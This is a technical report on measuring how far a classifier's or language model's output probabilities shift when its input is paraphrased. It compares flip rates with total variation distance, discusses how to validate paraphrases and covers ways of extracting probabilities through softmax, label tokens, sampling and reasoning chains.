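# Measuring how far a model's predictions move when its input is paraphrased

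## What the measurement compares

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers also give each label a probability, which can change when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Paraphrase sensitivity is the size of that change. Users phrase the same complaint or claim in many ways, and a classifier whose probabilities depend on the phrasing is responding to something besides the meaning.

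### From a text to a set of probabilities

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call a classifier probabilistic if it reports how likely each label is as well as which label it picks. Such a classifier first computes a score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In the textbook's example, the six scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The classifier picks the fifth label, the most probable, and the full list of six probabilities is its output distribution for that input.

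Sentiment classification is one of two classification tasks that recur in work on paraphrase. The model labels the attitude a text expresses as positive or negative, sometimes with "neutral" as a third option. One of the textbook's sample reviews praises a restaurant's "awesome caramel sauce and sweet toasty almonds", and the correct label is positive.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing people the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asking them to write new captions. In their instructions, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", which must be true if the premise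 is. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true, and it contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". Five annotators were unanimous on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, so a model that spreads its probability over two labels is not necessarily making a mistake.

An input paraphrase rewords the text to be classified without changing its meaning or correct label. In NLI, the premise, the hypothesis or both can be reworded. In an example from *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024), the premise describes a man with drops of perspiration on his forehead. It entails the hypothesis "Sweat built up upon his face", and it still does when a paraphrase changes that hypothesis to "The sweat had built up on his face". The measurement is how far the model's output distribution for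 the reworded pair, Q, is from its distribution for the original pair, P. It doesn't require knowing which distribution is more accurate.

### Flips and shifts

The quickest comparison of P with Q looks only at the most probable label. If that label differs between the two, the paraphrase has caused a label flip, and the share of cases with a flip is easy to compute and to explain. It can also rank two cases the wrong way round. Take two invented NLI pairs, with probabilities in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction:

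| | P (original) | Q (paraphrase) | Top label | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | entailment, then neutral | 0.20 |
| Pair B | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | entailment both times | 0.38 |

The last column is half the sum of the differences. For pair A, the differences of 0.20, 0.20 and 0 add up to 0.40, and half of that is 0.20. For pair B, the differences of 0.38, 0.29 and 0.09 add up to 0.76, and half of that is 0.38. We halve the sum because probability that leaves one label must move to another, so the full sum counts every movement twice.

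A count of flips includes pair A but not pair B, although the probabilities moved almost twice as far in B. A paraphrase changes the top label only if it closes the margin, the gap between the top two probabilities. The smallest shift that does this moves half the margin from the leading label to the runner-up, so a flip needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least half the margin. Pair A starts with a margin of 0.30 and needs a TV of only 0.15. Pair B starts with a margin of 0.97, so even a TV of 0.48 would not change its label. A flip rate therefore depends on both how far the paraphrases move the probabilities and how close the original inputs were to a decision boundary.

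The change in pair B can matter in use because many systems act on the top probability as well as the label. For instance, the sentiment system in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (Shroff, 2026) withholds its label when that probability is below 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.9, such a system would label the original of pair B automatically but pass the paraphrase to a person.

Large shifts without a flip also occur in real models. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a physics problem about the kinetic energy of a moving object, which also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. The model gave the correct answer, 36.0 joules, whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the natural-log probability of that answer was 1.03 lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, so its probability fell to roughly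 36% of its earlier value. A count of flips would have recorded no change. Changing an irrelevant number is not paraphrasing, but the shift is calculated in the same way. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) show a case where a flip follows the shift. As they removed accents from a French mathematics question, the probability of the correct answer changed first, and the model switched to a wrong answer only when more accents were gone.

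There is also a statistical argument for measuring shifts rather than counting flips. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to divide a recommendation between two patients competing for treatment, then added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds. They counted a flip when the second patient's probability rose from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. This rule counts a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.10 to 0.45. They judged flip rates easier to read but sensitive to the threshold. They chose 20 runs per condition to estimate the average shift, because estimating the flip rate precisely in each condition would have taken an impractical number of runs.

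Flips are still worth measuring, because a person who receives only a label will notice a flip and nothing else. But a flip rate has to be reported with its denominator. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the yes/no answer. If each paraphrase independently flips the answer 5% of the time, about 23% of questions count as flipped with five paraphrases per question, and about 40% with ten, while the share of input-paraphrase pairs with a flip stays at 5%. On a subset of 500 questions, *PSF-Med* compared its rate with the share of all paraphrase pairs that disagreed. Both measures ranked the models in the same order, but the values of two such rates are still not interchangeable.

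### Accuracy, uncertainty and instructions

Published work often reports the drop in accuracy under paraphrase, which is different from how far the predictions move. Accuracy compares each answer with the correct one and then averages, so a correct answer that turns wrong cancels a wrong answer that turns correct. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier BERT on 1,126 examples with two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". Its accuracy rose from 72.11% on the originals to 72.55% on the paraphrases, a net gain of five examples, but 107 of its predictions (9.50%) changed. Because there are only two labels, these figures imply that about 56 answers became correct and 51 became wrong.

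The same gap appears in newer models and other tasks. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. Accuracy can even improve when predictions change. When Shroff had AI models rewrite restaurant and service reviews, a sentiment classifier's output changed, and it labelled the rewritten versions more accurately.

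Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is consistently right or wrong across different wordings of a problem. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model answers two wordings of the same problem both correctly or both incorrectly. Two models with 80% accuracy can differ in consistency. A model that answers every wording correctly for 80% of problems and every wording incorrectly for the rest has a consistency of 1. A model that answers 80% of the wordings of each problem correctly has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

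Srikanth and colleagues chose correctness over probabilities because, they argue, a low probability for the right label may mean either that the model misread the sentence or that it understood the sentence but could not solve the problem. That is a good objection to interpreting a single probability. It has less force against a difference between P and Q, because the underlying problem is the same for both and its difficulty alone cannot produce a difference. Difficulty may still make a model more sensitive to wording, so a large distance does not prove that the model's only trouble is with language.

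Sensitivity to paraphrase also differs from uncertainty on a single input, which is usually measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A classifier that gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) both before and after a paraphrase is uncertain but perfectly stable. One that goes from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) has the same entropy both times but a TV of 0.85. In practice, uncertainty and sensitivity tend to be correlated. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that the entropy of a single answer from a medical image model predicted whether rewording would flip it, with a score of 0.823 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy can therefore help flag likely flips from a single answer, as one would expect if uncertain answers have small margins, but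 it cannot replace comparing P with Q.

Finally, sensitivity to input paraphrases differs from sensitivity to instruction paraphrases. A language model working as a classifier receives a task description, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", along with the review. Rewording only the description tests how much the model's predictions depend on the wording of its instructions. This test doesn't apply to a classifier trained for one task with no instructions in its input, but such a classifier can still be tested with input paraphrases. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) studied instruction paraphrases in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, using 30 wordings of each task description. In one of their examples, adding an article to the definition of a label changed the answer of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

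Errica and colleagues compute sensitivity by averaging the output distributions over all the wordings and taking the entropy of the average. This score can mix sensitivity with uncertainty, which they call "orthogonal to sensitivity". If all 30 wordings gave (0.5, 0.5), the average would have the highest possible entropy even though the predictions had not moved. A distance between P and Q would correctly be zero in this case. The entropy score isolates the effect of wording only when each wording yields one definite label.

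### The general formula

Suppose there are N inputs, and input *i* has Kᵢ paraphrases. Write Pᵢ for the output distribution on the original input, Qᵢₖ for the one on its *k*-th paraphrase, and *d* for whichever distance one has chosen. The average shift is

D = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ d(Pᵢ, Qᵢₖ)

The inner sum averages over the paraphrases of one input, and the outer sum averages over inputs. If the test set contains only pairs A and B, with one paraphrase per input and TV as the distance, D is (0.20 + 0.38)/2 = 0.29. The flip rate on the same data is one half, whether we count inputs or input-paraphrase pairs.

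The formula leaves most of the work undone. Whoever runs the measurement has to settle the following points, roughly in this order, since the early ones limit the later ones:

1. What to reword, and how to check that the correct label survives. In NLI, Verma and colleagues saw more changed predictions when both sentences were new than when only one was.
2. How to obtain P and Q. A trained classifier supplies them through its softmax. For language models, Yu and colleagues computed a probability for each candidate answer from the model's token probabilities, whereas Gibson and colleagues had the models state probabilities as numbers. These methods need not agree.
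3. Which distance to use. TV treats a move from entailment to neutral like a move from entailment to contradiction, which may or may not suit the purpose. Some other distances become infinite when a label has probability zero, so the answer depends on how P and Q were obtained.
4. How to average. The formula above gives every input equal weight, however many paraphrases it has; pooling all the pairs would favour inputs that are easy to paraphrase.
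5. How much movement to expect with no paraphrase at all. A distance is never negative, so random variation between runs does not cancel out in the average. It adds to D, and repeated runs on unchanged inputs are needed to find out how much.
6. How to compare tasks that differ in their number of labels, their typical margins and the kind of paraphrase they allow.
7. What size of shift counts as a fault. Mishra and colleagues fixed their threshold, a fall of 0.5 in natural-log probability, from a pilot sample before training the detector they went on to test. Setting such a line after seeing the results makes it easy to draw it wherever they look best.

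## Writing paraphrases that keep the correct answer

The distance between P and Q measures sensitivity to wording only if the original and the paraphrase have the same correct answer. Producing such pairs takes four steps: choosing which part of the input to reword, generating candidates, checking them, and recording the ones that fail.

Verma and colleagues started from 2,400 NLI pairs and had a paraphrasing model write three versions of every premise and hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all. They removed near-copies using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both. A cut-off of 0.75 left 2,449 sentences. Crowd workers then rated how well each one kept the original's meaning, from 0 to 100, and marked bad grammar. The 1,350 sentences that passed yielded 1,178 reworded pairs. The researchers read these and removed 52 whose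 correct label might have changed. Fewer than one in ten of the 14,400 sentences passed both filters, mostly because the paraphrasing model had barely altered the originals.

### Same meaning, same label

Raters had approved the sentences in those 52 pairs as close in meaning, but sentences that are close in meaning can still support different inferences. For example, the invented premise "Two men are jogging along the beach" entails "Two men are running". A thesaurus would list "sprinting" as a synonym for "running", but the premise does not entail "Two men are sprinting". A model that moves its probability from entailment to neutral or contradiction is right to do so, but a careless evaluator would count the large distance as a fault.

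Whether a small change of meaning matters depends on its direction and on the original label. If we treat entailment as strict logic, the possibilities are:

| Change | If the label was entailment | If it was contradiction | If it was neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis becomes more specific | may be lost | stays | may become contradiction |
| Hypothesis becomes vaguer | stays | may be lost | may become entailment |
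| Premise becomes more specific | stays | stays | may become either |
| Premise becomes vaguer | may be lost | may be lost | stays |

The first row of the table covers the "sprinting" example. Annotators of real NLI data judge what is likely rather than what is logically certain, so the table is a guide to where a paraphrase might change the correct answer.

The label can also stay the same when the meaning changes, and Srikanth and colleagues deliberately allowed this. In one of their tasks, the model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the hypothesis is that a man at a grocery checkout is smiling, and the extra sentence is "The man got a discount". They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase because it fits the same situation and still makes the smile more likely. They reject a rewording of "Both men are adjusting their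 wheels as they walk" in which skateboarders re-wax their boards instead. This standard suits their measure, which only records whether answers are correct. It is too loose for measuring the distance between probabilities, because the added coupon could reasonably make a model slightly more or less sure.

The same problem is harder to see in sentiment classification. Suppose a review reads "The waiter was rude and the soup was disgusting", and its paraphrase reads "The waiter was impolite and the soup was unpleasant". Both are negative. A classifier gives the original probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for negative, neutral and positive, and gives the paraphrase (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), a TV of 0.09. If 99 of 100 readers call the original negative and one calls it neutral, but 93 call the paraphrase negative and seven call it neutral, the TV between the readers' labels is 0.06. Much of the classifier's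 shift is therefore a correct response to milder words. "The waiter was rude and the soup was revolting" would have been a fairer test.

Language models often change tone when they rewrite. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three models paraphrase news items and scored the sentiment of each version from −1 to 1, subtracting its negative score from its positive score. In about 6.9% of GPT's paraphrases of items about COVID-19, the score moved by more than 0.5. Many of these paraphrases had a high BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. One fake item went from 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive to 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive. But a sentiment model produced these scores and may be sensitive to paraphrase, so human readers are needed to tell whether the tone changed or the classifier was unstable.

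Studies of freer rewriting also find changes in tone, though not always in the same direction. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 "improved" 749 argumentative texts, making 335 of them more than 20% less positive and 211 more than 20% more positive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that model revisions of essays increased both positive wording (by 37–54%) and negative wording (by 24–38%), whereas human revisions barely changed either. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice only partly helped in *Voice Under Revision* (2026), where models still made the narration of personal stories more retrospective and removed words such as "because".

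### What to reword

Rewording the premise and the hypothesis of an NLI pair one at a time shows which sentence causes a shift. Rewording both comes closer to testing how the model would treat a different writer's version of the problem, but the meaning can then change in either sentence. Verma and colleagues saw changed predictions rise by 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points when both sentences were reworded, but only 122 of their final pairs were of this kind, so a rise of five points is about six pairs.

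Everything in the input except the paraphrased text should stay fixed. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions but kept the answer options and their order, because changing the order can by itself change a model's answer.

A paraphrase of a long review can reword one sentence or the whole text. Rewording one sentence makes the change easy to find and check. However, it may produce a small distance between predictions simply because most of the review is the same, so results from the two designs should not be averaged together. Rewording the whole text better resembles the variation between real reviewers, but a checker has to compare the tone of every sentence.

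### Who writes the paraphrases

People produce the most varied paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues showed crowd workers the whole problem and, to discourage copying, displayed the word overlap with the original as they typed. An author then validated every paraphrase. The team compared the resulting 7,782 human paraphrased problems with 7,295 from two language models. The human versions differed more from the originals in vocabulary and syntax on all four datasets. On three of the four, the classifier RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases than on the human ones. Automatic paraphrases may therefore make a model look more consistent than it would be with human writers. Part of the gap could arise because the language models saw only the sentence to be reworded and not its context.

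Writing paraphrases by hand is impractical at scale, so researchers usually use language models. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five versions of almost 53,000 questions. The share of faulty paraphrases depends on the task and the prompt. In *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), annotators read about 5,000 instruction paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo and found 90% correct for one set of tasks and 84% for another. The prompting method with the best rate on the first set (96%) had the worst on the second (81%). Newer models should do better, but because the error rate varies between tasks, it is worth measuring on one's own data.

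The model that writes the paraphrases should not be among those tested. A language model tends to write sentences to which it assigns high probability, and these may be easier for it than for other models. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) excluded its two generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, from testing for this reason. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both to paraphrase and to answer. Lunardi and colleagues also included their paraphraser, GPT-4o mini, among the 34 models they tested.

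Two older methods remain useful. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording without anyone specifying how. It takes little effort, but it gives little control and can lose tone or idiom. Rule-based edits, such as expanding "can't" to "cannot" or swapping words from a fixed list, give exact control and a clear record of what changed. However, they cover only a few of the ways people rephrase, and swaps from a fixed list don't take context into account.

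### Which kinds of change matter

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) groups paraphrases by whether they change single words, change sentence structure, or spread the meaning over different words, with a remaining group that includes reordering, additions and deletions. Additions and deletions need the closest checking because they alter content as well as length.

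Chataigner and colleagues tested five kinds of controlled paraphrase separately: prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style and African American English. They compared these with free paraphrases, whose generators were not told what kind of change to make. Nine models answered questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Averaging over the kinds hid opposite effects. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.12% relative to the originals across all controlled paraphrases, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms.

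Some of their most striking results deserve caution. Falcon-7B-Instruct gained 6% on MMLU from synonyms, but its original accuracy was 24.9% on questions with four options, so it was guessing. Gemma-3-12B, the strongest model tested, lost 7.3% on BBQ's questions about disability when the voice changed. It was not guessing, but some of that loss could come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators accepted only 33–39% of the generated voice changes, and 43% of those that the automatic filter let through.

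An earlier and larger study of instruction paraphrases, *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), applied 26 kinds of change to the instructions of 120 tasks and tested five models. Vocabulary changes produced the largest median gain (1.26%), just ahead of syntax changes (1.19%). Prompt length, vocabulary diversity and similarity to training data did not explain all the gains. But one successful rewording replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction that listed the labels positive, negative and neutral. The list gave the model new information, so that gain is not evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

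Both studies report accuracy or task scores, so their rankings of the kinds of change may not hold for distances between predictions. It therefore helps to record what kind of change each paraphrase makes and report the distance for each kind as well as the average.

### Three ways to check a paraphrase

The entailment check treats two sentences as equivalent if each entails the other. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) gives the example of "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally", which share few words. The check gives an NLI model the original as premise and the paraphrase as hypothesis, then swaps them, and accepts the pair only if the model predicts entailment both times. Replacing "running" with "sprinting" should fail, because sprinting entails running but not the reverse.

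A check that requires entailment in both directions rejects many rewordings that a person would accept as paraphrases. In the corpus behind *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64% of the pairs they called paraphrases, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. Srikanth and colleagues tried the check and found it too strict for their purpose. This strictness is mostly an advantage when measuring a distance between probabilities, though it also removes some of the more inventive paraphrases.

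A similarity check turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 for similar sentences. Chataigner and colleagues compared several cut-offs with human judgements and chose 0.75 for the Sentence-BERT model. Changing the cut-off made little difference with BERTScore or with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, so these scores hardly separated good paraphrases from bad ones. Embedding similarity can catch paraphrases that drift off the subject, but it is poor at catching changes of tone, as the news items showed, and a high cut-off favours paraphrases that change little of the wording.

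Human rating is the standard for the other two, but its reliability depends on what raters are asked to judge. Srikanth and colleagues had four people judge the same 100 paraphrases in context, and their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, agreement between two annotators was 0.75–0.79 on formal style but only 0.16–0.23 on synonyms, mostly because they disagreed about what sounded natural. Raters should see the whole input, since a sentence that looks equivalent on its own may change the answer when read with its premise. Having other people label the paraphrase without seeing the original also helps, because it tests the label directly. For sentiment, they can also rate the strength of the feeling.

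A model's behaviour cannot replace these checks. Lunardi and colleagues argued that their paraphrases were sound partly because models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But the number of distinct answers cannot fall as the set grows, even if the paraphrases are bad. They also found the same average accuracy, 0.54, on the first and fifth paraphrases. This shows that the two were equally hard, but not that either kept the meaning. They left manual checks for later work.

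### When the model under test is the judge

An NLI model can check the paraphrases used to test it. Arakelyan and colleagues did this, generating rewordings of each hypothesis until the model under test had classified five as equivalent. This makes the result circular, because a model that misreads an unusual phrase will probably classify the paraphrase as not equivalent, and the check will discard it. The same misreading would probably have changed the model's prediction when the paraphrase was paired with the premise. The check therefore tends to remove the paraphrases most likely to produce a large distance, and the average distance comes out too low.

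An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 valid paraphrases well, with an average TV of 0.04, and misreads the other 20, with an average of 0.30. The average over all 100 is 0.092. If the model accepts 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, 76 and 8 paraphrases remain, and their average is 0.065, about 30% below the true value.

The model can also err by accepting a faulty paraphrase. If it doesn't distinguish "running" from "sprinting", it will tend to give both the same prediction, which adds a small distance to the average where a large one would have been correct. This too makes the model look stable. It doesn't always happen, because a model may classify two sentences as equivalent when it compares them directly and still give different predictions when each is paired with a premise.

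Two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 accepted pairs equivalent. This is good evidence that few faulty paraphrases got through, but the sample excluded valid paraphrases that the models had rejected. Comparing models is also problematic because each one selects its own test set, and a model that rejects more of its difficult cases gets an easier test.

The circular check can still show, without an outside judge, that a model contradicts itself if it accepts two hypotheses as equivalent and then gives them different labels beside the same premise. For estimating how far predictions move, a separate checker is better because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model under test, and every model can be tested on the same paraphrases. If the checker and the model learned from the same NLI data, the checker is only partly independent, so people should still inspect a sample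 of the paraphrases it accepts and rejects.

### Typical and worst-case paraphrases

A random sample of valid paraphrases estimates how far a prediction typically moves, which suits an evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users will experience. If the evaluator expects users to look for a wording that gets past a filter, it is more useful to estimate the worst case by searching for the paraphrase that moves the prediction most. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) observes that most paraphrase tests aim to preserve meaning and vary the language, and argues for also generating paraphrases that expose a model's weak points.

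The average and worst-case distances can be far apart, and the worst case found depends on how many paraphrases we draw. If the distances for one input are spread evenly between 0 and 0.30, the expected average is 0.15 for any number of paraphrases, but the expected maximum is 0.25 with five and about 0.29 with twenty. A worst-case result should therefore be reported with the number of paraphrases drawn.

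A search for the paraphrase that moves the prediction most also tends to select faulty paraphrases, because one that changes the correct answer is likely to cause the largest shift. If 2% of candidates are faulty, a set of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A person should read every paraphrase that a search selects, even if spot checks are enough for a random sample.

Even a random sample of paraphrases can represent the wrong population. When Chataigner and colleagues sorted their free paraphrases by kind, formal style and synonyms dominated and changes of preposition were rare. An average over such a sample measures how one model responds to the kinds of paraphrase another model tends to produce. Common shortcuts also shift the result. When several rewordings passed, Verma and colleagues kept the one that raters found most similar to the original, which probably favours small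 distances. When no paraphrase passed, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence, which would count as a distance of zero. If this happened for 20% of inputs, a true average of 0.10 would appear as 0.08. It is better to leave these inputs out and report how many there were.

### How faulty paraphrases inflate the distance

Some faulty paraphrases will pass any check. If they make up a share *e* of the test set, the measured average is

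D_measured = (1 − e) × D_valid + e × D_faulty

where D_valid is the average distance on valid paraphrases and D_faulty the average on faulty ones. D_faulty is usually much larger, so a small share has a large effect. It also differs between models, as in this invented comparison with 10% faulty paraphrases:

| | D_valid | D_faulty | D_measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.104 |
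| Model 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.097 |

Model 1's predictions change less on valid paraphrases, and it is better at detecting when the meaning has changed, yet it gets the worse score. Errors in the test set can therefore lower a model's score for responding correctly to a change in meaning.

A record of rejected candidates helps to estimate how much faulty paraphrases distort the measured average. It should hold each candidate's text, generator and kind of change, the result of each check, and the reason for rejection. Reading a random sample of accepted paraphrases gives an estimate of *e*, and running the model on candidates that people rejected for a changed meaning gives a rough value for D_faulty. That value is probably too high, because people tend to catch the more blatant errors. Subtracting *e* × D_faulty from the measured average and dividing by 1 − *e* therefore gives a cautious, low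 estimate of D_valid.

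## Getting the output distribution from the model

The evaluator needs the model's output distribution for every original (P) and every paraphrase (Q). A classifier trained for the task outputs these directly. With a general language model, the evaluator can either read the probabilities it assigns to the label words or run it many times on each text and count its answers. The two methods can give different distributions for the same model and text, so a reported distance is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the method.

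### The softmax of a trained classifier

Developers make a fine-tuned classifier by giving a language model a final layer with one score per label and training it on labelled examples. To obtain P, the evaluator splits the original text into tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), runs the model once and applies the softmax to the scores. The evaluator then does the same with the paraphrase to obtain Q. All the probability goes to the labels, because the final layer has no other outputs. For 500 inputs with five paraphrases each, this takes 3,000 runs of a model that is usually small.

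Most failures on this route are simple mistakes. If dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, is left on, two runs on the same text will differ. Many classifiers ignore everything beyond a maximum length, so a longer paraphrase of a long review may lose its last sentence, which may contain the verdict. Two NLI classifiers may list their labels in different orders, so that the third number means contradiction for one and entailment for the other.

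A subtler problem is that the distance depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a classifier scores three labels 2, 1 and 0 on the original input, and 1, 2 and 0 on the paraphrase. The softmax turns these into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), so the TV is 0.42. A second classifier whose scores are twice as large picks the same labels, but its TV is 0.75. A model can therefore have a larger average distance just because its probabilities are more extreme.

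### The probabilities of label words

A general language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the task description and the text, ends it where the answer should begin, and reads the probabilities of the words that stand for the labels. One run per text is enough if every label is a single token. Models treat "positive", "Positive" and "positive" with a space before it as different tokens, so the evaluator should add up the probabilities of all versions of each label.

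Some labels need more than one token, and the first token doesn't always distinguish them. For example, "very positive" and "very negative" both start with "very". The usual solution is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds each complete label to the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This takes up to one run per label. Labels with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities because each extra token adds a factor below 1.

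Mishra and colleagues used teacher forcing to score the correct answers to their physics problems, partly because the score doesn't depend on sampling settings and can be computed even when the model's own answer can't be parsed. They point out that a full distribution over free-form answers would require repeated sampling or a restricted vocabulary of answers, both of which add work and error. Classification is easier because there are only a few labels to score.

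Teacher forcing also produces a probability for answers the model would never give. In one of the physics problems, the correct torque was 6.928 newton-metres, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered wrongly in all four versions. Changing an irrelevant torque from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered the natural-log probability of the correct answer from −45.5 to −55.6, making it more than 20,000 times less likely. But both probabilities were below 10⁻¹⁹, so the change could not have visibly affected the model's answers.

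The evaluator must also read the probabilities at the position of the label. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, had five language models classify tweets about female British politicians as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, using four prompts with different amounts of instruction. They averaged the probabilities over all the tokens in each response and compared the averages for two prompts using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. For tweets whose label changed between prompts, the average JSD was at most 0.006 for Mistral and below 0.0001 for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Only Flan-T5 had a clearly higher average JSD for these tweets (0.064–0.087) than for tweets whose label stayed the same (0.006–0.009).

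Dutta and Banducci took the low values as a sign that the models' distributions changed little, but averaging over the whole response dilutes any change in the label. If one token in 30 depends on the label and the other 29 stay the same, even a complete reversal gives a TV of only about 0.03. Dilution cannot fully explain Gemma's values, which were below 0.0000001, so something else in the calculation probably also flattened the distributions. When the label changes but the distance is near zero, it is worth checking where the probabilities came from.

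### Counting labels in repeated samples

Sampling requires only the text of the model's answers. The evaluator runs the same prompt several times, assigns each answer to a label, and divides the count for each label by the number of runs. With 20 samples per text, the 3,000 runs in the earlier example become 60,000. The estimated probabilities are then multiples of 0.05, and their random error adds to the measured distance.

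Sampling settings can change the result much more than one might expect. The temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, while lower values favour the most probable tokens. The top-p setting keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a chosen share and discards the rest. Suppose we sample the two invented NLI pairs from the start of the report with a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.9, and each label is one token:

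| | TV of the model's own probabilities | P after the settings | Q after the settings | TV after the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.20 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| Pair B | 0.38 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The settings almost quadruple the shift in pair A and erase the larger shift in pair B. They make the measurement close to a count of label flips, however many samples we take. Someone testing a deployed system should use that system's settings. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens is better for estimating the model's own probabilities.

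Asking the model to state its probabilities as numbers, as Gibson and colleagues did, takes less compute. But the model generates those numbers as part of its answer, so they may not match how often it would choose each label.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the same question can lead to different chains. The probability of a label is then an average over all the chains the model might write:

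P(label | text) = Σ P(chain | text) × P(label | text, chain)

The sum runs over every possible chain. There are too many to list, so the evaluator usually has to sample chains and count their final labels.

Reading the label's probability after a single chain does not solve the problem, because by then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. Suppose 70% of a model's chains conclude "entailment" and 30% conclude "neutral", each giving its conclusion a probability of 0.99. One chain for the original and one for the paraphrase would then reach different conclusions 42% of the time by chance, with a TV of 0.98 when they do. The average distance would be 0.41 even if the paraphrase had no effect. If the interface provides the final probabilities, averaging them over many chains would fix this and be slightly more precise than counting labels.

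Reading the label's probability before the model starts reasoning measures an immediate guess, which the model would never output in normal use. Mishra and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model trained to reason was sensitive to irrelevant details in 27.1% of their problem families, compared with 50% for Qwen. But they did not confirm whether the answer they scored came before or after the model's reasoning, so the 27.1% may describe immediate guesses rather than reasoned answers.

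Some earlier work used one chain of thought per wording. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the models answered each one by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The entropy of the ten answers averaged 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 bits for GPT-4. This entropy measures how much the answers varied across wordings, but it doesn't provide P or Q, because a single answer to each wording doesn't show how likely the model was to give a different one.

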